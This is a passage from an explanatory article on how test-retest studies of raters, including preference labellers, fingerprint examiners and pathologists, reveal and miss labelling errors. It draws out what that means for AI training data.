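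Defenders of the standard approach reply that a richer model could include separate parameters for each rater or item. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four types of response need different treatment, not just more parameters in one noise model. They add that inconsistent annotators in the PluriHarms data gave lower harm ratings, so the noise is not neutral, although their measure of inconsistency could have produced part of that pattern. A richer model could in principle represent raters with no view, but in the example it would need repeated answers to identify them.

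### Swapping people's choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone secretly changed their choice. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness", and first studied it by asking people to choose between photographs of faces. Wu recruited 50 workers through Prolific and showed each 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset published by Anthropic. The workers picked the better response in each pair. For half of the pairs, they then saw one response alone, under a heading that said they had selected it, and explained why it was better.

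In four cases per worker, the page showed the response they had rejected. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. The other 91% are better described as unreported than unnoticed, because nine workers who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards.

The explanations also suggest that many workers retained something of their original judgment. In 69 of the 200 cases (34.5%), the explanation fitted the response the worker had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases (21%), it fitted the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. Language models sorted the explanations, and Wu reports that all the classifications were checked by hand.

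The experiment does not show that the preferences were unstable, because no worker faced the same choice twice. A worker could fail to object to a swap and still pick the original response again the next day. Wu leaves the stability of preferences over time to future research. In an ordinary labelling project, the software records the first choice and nobody swaps it, so a failure to notice swaps does not by itself put wrong labels in the data.

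The results show that people can explain a choice they did not make, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a real preference. This is another reason to hide raters' earlier answers in a retest.

Workers in the study also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs. If one response in each pair was better, at least 22% of the labels in the two sets combined were wrong. But workers could not report a tie, so some of the disagreement may come from pairs in which neither response was better.

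### Judging one's own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from reasonable differences in interpretation. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it.

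A label counts as an error only if no annotator who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. An item can therefore have several correct labels, and two conflicting labels do not prove a mistake. Annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations (88.6%). Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels (14.7%) were errors. The paper also reports that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. That count must use a looser definition, since 129 errors cannot affect more than 129 items.

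One item shows why a withdrawn label is hard to interpret. In its first sentence, a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and in its second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents. The annotator later rejected that explanation, although two colleagues accepted it. By then the annotator had read a colleague's explanation that the text gives only the lowest price. The annotator may have spotted the mistake independently or been persuaded by the colleague's argument.

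In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data under two definitions of error. In the first, each item has one true label, inferred from the annotators' consensus, and any other label is an error. In the second, each annotator has their own truth, and a label is an error if the annotator later rejects the explanation they gave for it.

Ambiguity had opposite effects under the two definitions. With a shared truth, it multiplied the odds of an error by 9.05, raising the error rate for an otherwise typical item from about 6% to 35%. With individual truths, it multiplied the odds by 0.68, lowering the rate from about 8% to 6%. Annotators departed from the consensus more often on ambiguous items but were more willing to stand by their own labels. Part of the increase under a shared truth may arise because the researchers used the annotations themselves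 to identify ambiguous items.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, mainly because differences between annotators explained much more of the variation in self-rejected labels than differences between items did. This conclusion is tentative because the study had only four annotators. Some people may be more willing than others to reject their own work, which would produce large differences between annotators even if every item had one right label. Chew and colleagues also warn that annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

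### What the minimum means

When raters judge a factual quality, such as whether a summary contains an invented quotation, d/2 is a minimum error rate even if they change their minds for good reasons. The main exceptions are borderline items that the instructions do not settle, and using (d − s)/2 instead can allow for those.

For questions of taste, d/2 is the minimum rate at which a person's answers depart from whatever fixed preference the researcher assumes. The researcher might, for example, treat the answer a person would choose most often as their true preference. Someone who picks A three times in four then departs from it in 25% of answers, and a long series of paired repeats would give a minimum of 18.75%. These departures could be mistakes, changes of mind or signs of a weak preference, and d/2 can't distinguish between them.

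The minimum is still useful if no true preference exists, because it limits how well anyone can predict the answers. A model that makes one fixed prediction per item must be wrong at least once whenever a rater gives two different answers to the same item. In the memory study's retest, such a model could match at most 126 of the 150 answers, or 84%, even if every participant accurately reported what they wanted on both days.

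## Mistakes that repeat and go undetected

Because a retest misses the mistakes that a rater repeats, two raters with the same self-disagreement rate can have very different error rates.

### The repeat share

Suppose each item has one right label out of two, and a rater has the same error rate, ε, in both rounds. Let the *repeat share*, ρ, be the fraction of first-round mistakes that the rater makes again in the second round. The rater corrects the other mistakes, which produces conflicts on ε(1 − ρ) of the items. For the error rate to stay the same, the rater must make equally many new mistakes on other items, and these produce as many conflicts again. So d = 2ε(1 − ρ), and

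ε = d/(2(1 − ρ)).

The table shows three invented raters who each label 1,000 items twice.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the first round | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Mistakes repeated in the second round | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Mistakes corrected in the second round | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New mistakes in the second round | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Items with conflicting labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
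| Repeat share | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Error rate | 5% | 10% | 50% |

All three raters would produce 100 conflicts and 900 matches, a self-disagreement rate of 10%. They differ only in how many of the matching pairs are wrong, and a project can't count those without the correct labels.

The earlier assumptions that narrowed the range of error rates were, in effect, assumptions about ρ. If a rater's errors are independent and equally likely on every item, ρ equals ε, so a rater who is wrong 20% of the time repeats 20% of their mistakes. If some items are harder than others, mistakes cluster on the hard ones and ρ is higher. If the rater is more often right than wrong on every item, ρ is below one half, which is why the error rate could not exceed d.

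Memory also raises the share of mistakes that repeat. If a rater has a 20% chance of error on every item and copies half of their first answers from memory, they repeat 60% of their mistakes.

With more than two labels, a rater can give an item one wrong label the first time and a different wrong label the second. If this happens on a share w of the items, and ρ counts only mistakes repeated with the same wrong label, the numerator of the formula becomes d + w. The same self-disagreement rate and repeat share then imply a higher error rate.

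### Fingerprint examiners after seven months

Measuring ρ requires repeated items with independently established answers. Fingerprint researchers can get both, because they can collect prints from known fingers.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test. Each examiner received 25 pairs of prints from that test, without knowing that they were repeats. Each pair consisted of a print like those left at crime scenes and a usually clearer one taken under controlled conditions. Examiners could decide that the prints came from the same finger, rule this out or reach no conclusion.

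The examiners gave the same answer both times on 85.9% of pairs from different fingers and about 90% of pairs from the same finger. Most of the changes did not involve a false match or a false exclusion. On 645 pairs from different fingers, examiners changed their decision 91 times, always between a correct exclusion and no conclusion. Ulery and colleagues do not count "no conclusion" as an error, because there is no answer key for whether a print contains enough information to decide. Requiring one right answer per pair would give a minimum error rate of 7.1%, even though none of these decisions was a false match.

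The next table shows what happened to the real mistakes.

| Mistake in the initial test | Cases retested | Same mistake again | No conclusion | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False match (different fingers) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| False exclusion (same finger) | 226 | 68 (30.1%) | 111 | 47 |

Four cases are too few to show that examiners rarely repeat false matches. Even if examiners repeated half of their false matches, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four recurred. The initial test is somewhat more informative, since no two of its 169 examiners made the same false match.

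The figure for false exclusions is more reliable. Examiners repeated 30.1% of them, but wrongly excluded only 3.0% of the same-finger pairs they had not wrongly excluded before. A false exclusion was therefore about ten times as likely on a pair the examiner had already wrongly excluded. Memory is an unlikely explanation after seven months, so some combinations of examiner and print seem to have had a much higher chance of error than others.

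These results can be used to compare the minimum error rate with the actual one. For pairs from the same finger, each decision can be labeled either "exclusion" or "anything else." Examiners wrongly excluded 6.3% of such pairs in the initial test. Applying the retest rates to this figure gives an error rate of 4.7% in the second round and a self-disagreement rate of 7.2%. Without ground truth, a retest would have shown only that the average error rate across the two rounds was at least 3.6%. The actual average was 5.5%, and the 1.9-point difference consists of false exclusions that examiners made both times.

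The true repeat share may be higher than 30.1%, because the researchers retested at most five false exclusions per examiner. This limit underrepresents examiners who made many such mistakes, and they may also have repeated more of them.

Examiners also rated the difficulty of each comparison. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated medium or easier, but 69% of those they had rated difficult. However, the ratings did not predict which false exclusions they would repeat. Asking raters which items they find hard may therefore help identify labels they would change on a second pass, but not mistakes they would repeat.

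Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19% of the false exclusions. They attribute part of the difference from the original examiners' repeat rate to skill. A small number of examiners with high error rates could account for many of the false exclusions, and a colleague chosen at random would probably be better. The 72 examiners made false exclusions in 8.8% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. If the same examiner checked every exclusion months later, undetected false exclusions would remain in an estimated 2.7% of these comparisons, compared with 1.7% if a colleague checked independently.

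### Pathologists rereading the same biopsies

Stable mistakes were more common in a study of skin biopsies, *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017). The researchers had 187 pathologists sort the biopsies into five classes, from benign to thicker invasive melanoma. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists reread the same cases on glass slides, in a new order and without knowing that they were repeats. The researchers compared the initial diagnoses with the consensus of three experienced specialists.

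The pathologists gave the same class twice in 66.9% of cases, but their first diagnoses matched the panel's in only 52.1%. The table breaks these figures down by first diagnosis.

| First diagnosis | Same class on rereading | Panel chose the same class | Minimum repeat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: benign or mildly abnormal | 77% | 33% | 65% |
| II: moderately abnormal | 35% | 28% | 10% |
| III: severely abnormal, or melanoma in situ | 60% | 47% | 24% |
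| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 67% | 0% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 88% | 0% |
| All | 67% | 52% | 31% |

The last column follows from the other two if the panel's diagnosis is correct and the 118 pathologists who reread cases were as accurate as the full group. When pathologists first chose class I, they were right in at most 33% of cases but chose it again in 77%. They therefore chose class I wrongly both times in at least 44% of these cases, which is 65% of their wrong class I diagnoses.

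Self-agreement was similar for class I (77%) and class V (83%), but the panel confirmed 33% of class I diagnoses and 88% of class V diagnoses. A retest alone would have made diagnoses in the two classes look almost equally trustworthy.

Results for class I were so poor partly because the researchers chose difficult cases. The panel placed only 10% of the study's cases in class I, compared with about 83% of biopsies in ordinary practice. Elmore and colleagues estimate that the panel would confirm 92% of class I diagnoses in practice.

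Across all five classes, pathologists repeated between 31% and 65% of their errors, if the error rate was the same in both rounds. The published tables don't narrow this range because they don't show how often pathologists switched from one wrong class to another.

The study also shows that an upper limit on error based on consistency can be badly wrong. The pathologists disagreed with themselves 33.1% of the time. If each had been more likely to choose the right class than any other on every case, and their answers had been independent, their expected error rate could not have exceeded 33.1%. Their actual error rate was 47.9%. The lower bounds of 16.6% from d/2 and 18.8% from the formula for five labels were correct, but far below the actual rate.

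Of the diagnoses that differed from the panel's, 87% were less severe. The large share of serious cases doesn't fully explain this, because the same pattern appeared in cases the panel placed in class III, where a random slip could go in either direction. Pathologists chose a less severe class for these cases 54% of the time and a more severe one 6% of the time. They probably drew the boundaries between classes in different places from the panel, and the researchers had not given them standard definitions.

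The panel may have been wrong in some cases, since no biological test could settle the diagnoses. The researchers also tried two other references: the most common diagnosis among pathologists with specialist training and the most common diagnosis among all participants. Pathologists disagreed with each of the three references on more than 40% of cases in each of the middle classes. But all three references are human judgments, so none can reveal a mistake that most experts share.

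A similar pair of studies on breast biopsies had better results. *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2016) reports how consistently 49 pathologists interpreted 60 specimens each, with at least nine months between readings. *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, a trade press article in CLP, gives accuracy figures for 115 pathologists, measured against an expert panel's diagnoses.

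| Diagnosis | Same pathologist agrees on rereading (Jackson and colleagues) | Two pathologists agree (Jackson and colleagues) | Pathologist agrees with panel (CLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (non-invasive cancer) | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal but not cancerous cells) | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% | 87% |

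Here, self-agreement was within five percentage points of accuracy for every diagnosis. The comparison is rough because the groups of pathologists differed in size and the two studies may have sorted cases into rows differently. These percentages aren't enough to calculate a repeat share, because they don't show how often a pathologist's two matching diagnoses were both wrong. The accuracy figures also group cases by the panel's diagnosis, whereas the skin biopsy table groups them by the pathologist's. When cases in the skin study were grouped by the panel's diagnosis, accuracy was 92% for class I, 72% for class V, and 25% to 43% for the classes in between.

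According to CLP, pathologists objected that the breast study did not reflect how they normally work. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in the skin study, where participants saw one slide per case and could not order further tests or ask a colleague. These limits are good reasons not to treat the results as hospital error rates, but they matter less for comparing consistency with accuracy, since both were measured under similar conditions.

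### Applying these figures to raters of text

Raters repeated 30% of their false exclusions and at least 65% of their wrong class I diagnoses, so a labelling project has no standard repeat share to use. The share it assumes greatly affects the estimated error rate. In the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters contradicted themselves on 25.6% of the offensive-language items, which had two possible labels. If each item had one right label, a repeat share of 30% would imply an error rate of 18%, and 65% would imply 37%.

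People who rate text may repeat a larger share of their mistakes than fingerprint examiners do. Many retests happen within a single session, so raters can remember their answers. A phrase such as "the more helpful response" is also easier to misinterpret consistently than "the same finger". But tired or careless raters may make more random mistakes, which would lower the share they repeat.

ρ may be impossible to measure for personal preferences, as in the memory study, because there is no answer key. Tasks with checkable answers, such as finding factual errors in a summary, are better suited to measuring it.

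### Why a "true score" can be wrong

Psychologists have a standard theory of reliability, called classical test theory, that can make a consistent rater sound more accurate than they are. It describes an observed score, x, as

x = τ + u,

where τ is the average score that the rater would give the item over many repetitions and u is a random deviation on one occasion. The theory calls τ the *true score*, but it need not be correct. If a rater gives a response 80 on average and it deserves 60, the true score is still 80. Some writers call the score that the item actually deserves, here 60, the *platonic true score*.

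A stable mistake is part of τ, so reducing random deviations does not correct it. The standard error of measurement describes how far scores vary around the rater's own average, not how far they are from the right score.

Reliability does limit how closely scores can follow the platonic true score, t. Suppose the random deviations are unrelated to τ, to t and to one another. Only τ then contributes to the covariance between a rater's scores and t, so

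correlation of x with t = (correlation of τ with t) × SD(τ)/SD(x).

The two rounds of a retest also have only τ in common. Their correlation, r, is therefore the share of the variance in scores that comes from τ, or SD(τ)²/SD(x)². Substituting √r for SD(τ)/SD(x) gives

correlation of x with t = √r × (correlation of τ with t) ≤ √r.

In the study of translation scores by Kocmi and colleagues, the retest correlation for Error Span Annotation was 0.403. If these assumptions hold, the scores' correlation with the right scores could be at most 0.63, and it would be that high only if each annotator's average scores followed the right scores perfectly. If the averages were unrelated to the right scores, that correlation would be zero, but the retest correlation would still be 0.403.

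A stable bias can raise the ceiling while making the scores worse. Suppose response length influences a rater's scores but is unrelated to quality in the sample. The table compares this rater with an otherwise identical rater who ignores length.

| | Influenced by length | Ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 100 | 100 |
| Variance from length | 100 | 0 |
| Variance from random error | 50 | 50 |
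| Reliability, r | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Ceiling, √r | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Actual correlation with quality | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The biased rater is more reliable because an item's length is the same both times, so its effect on the scores repeats. Training that removed the bias would improve the rater's scores but lower their reliability. Anyone who chose between these two raters by retest correlation would choose the worse one.

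### Where stable mistakes come from

An annotator who judges chatbot responses may apply the wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. An annotator who always takes it to mean informative can score highly on a retest because they do prefer the responses they choose, even though the project meant to measure a different preference.

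Suppose a rater is asked to choose the more helpful response but misreads the instruction and always chooses the more informative one. If the same response is both more helpful and more informative on 75% of pairs, the rater would be wrong on the other 25% but would give the same answers on a retest. If the rater also made random slips, a retest would reveal those slips but leave most of the errors caused by the misreading undetected.

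Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they interpret the criteria and testing statistically whether different groups use the same item differently. The statistical tests are less useful if everyone misreads an instruction the same way. Even when they show a difference, someone still has to decide which interpretation was intended.

Evaluators who lack a skill can also repeat the same mistake. Someone who cannot tell whether a program works may judge it by its tidy layout or clear comments, which look just as convincing on a second reading. Someone who does not check sources may accept the same invented citation each time. Pathologists who read fewer breast biopsies each week agreed less with the expert panel, which suggests that experience matters too.

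Asking raters how confident they are may not help. In the skin study by Elmore and colleagues, 86% of the pathologists said they were moderately to extremely confident in their assessments of such biopsies.

Raters may also consistently prefer long or confident answers. Suppose one response states a wrong date confidently, and another gives the right date with "probably" before it. A rater who goes by tone will choose the wrong response each time, even if the two responses swap left and right positions. Whether such a preference is a mistake depends on the task. Length can legitimately affect which answer someone likes, but it shouldn't affect a judgment of factual accuracy.

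Stable mistakes are particularly harmful in training data because a model can learn them. Random mistakes mostly make good and bad responses harder to tell apart, and collecting more labels can compensate for them. But if raters consistently favor longer responses, a reward model cannot distinguish that bias from a preference for better answers. If the same raters also supply the test labels, a model that learns their bias will look more accurate than one that doesn't.

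An automated annotator can score almost the same on every run and still disagree with human labels. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) had GPT-4o sort news articles into 17 topics. Its average score against human labels was 0.722 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across three runs. Some of the mismatches may be the human's mistakes, since one person labelled the test set. Similar overall scores also don't prove that the model gave each article the same label in every run.

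### Filtering by consistency

Some projects remove raters who often contradict themselves. This can work well if inconsistency is the main problem, but it can also remove the more accurate raters.

Suppose 80 of a project's 100 raters have an independent 15% chance of error on every item. The other 20 share a misreading that makes them wrong every time on the same quarter of the items, and they are always right on the rest. All items have two labels.

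| | 80 raters who make random slips | 20 raters who share a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disagreement rate | 25.5% | 0% |
| Error rate | 15% | 25% |

If the project drops everyone whose self-disagreement rate is above 20%, only the raters who misread the instructions remain, and the average error rate rises from 17% to 25%. The majority vote of five randomly chosen raters would be wrong on about 6% of items before filtering and on 25% afterwards, regardless of how many of the remaining raters voted.

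The example is deliberately extreme. In a real project, careless raters may be both less consistent and less accurate, in which case removing them would help. But the retest cannot show whether the less consistent raters are also less accurate.

Discarding inconsistent labels instead of raters has the same limitation. Suppose someone kept only the skin biopsies that a pathologist put in the same class twice. If the panel's diagnoses are correct and the retested pathologists were as accurate as the full group, at least 22% of the remaining diagnoses would still be wrong, including at least 57% of those in class I. A similar filter would work better for fingerprints, since examiners failed to repeat 70% of their false exclusions.

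### Averaging

Averaging a rater's repeated answers reduces random variation, but the result approaches that rater's own average, which includes any stable mistakes. Averaging answers from different raters can also cancel out mistakes peculiar to one person, but not mistakes that all the raters share.

Suppose every rater on a 100-point scale scores responses 9 points too high because of a shared misunderstanding. Individual raters also have lasting biases with a standard deviation of 12 points, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The typical error, measured as the root mean squared error, is then:

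- 18.0 points for a single score
- 15.3 points for the average of ten independent scores from one rater
- 10.3 points for the average of one score from each of ten raters

With more raters, the typical error falls toward 9 points but never below it. The average still becomes very repeatable, because a new group of raters with the same misunderstanding would give almost the same average score.

When the panel placed a skin biopsy in class II, 63% of pathologists' diagnoses were class I and 25% were class II. This suggests that if more pathologists had been consulted, their most common answer would still have been class I for many of these cases. Any two pathologists disagreed on 45% of all cases, which proves an average error rate of at least 23%, less than half the 47.9% measured against the panel.

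Artstein recommends drawing annotators from a well-defined population, so that researchers know which assumptions they share before reading the guidelines. This makes agreement easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether those assumptions are right. Mixing in items with known answers, such as the false error marks that Riley and colleagues planted among translators' real ones, can reveal stable mistakes, including shared ones.
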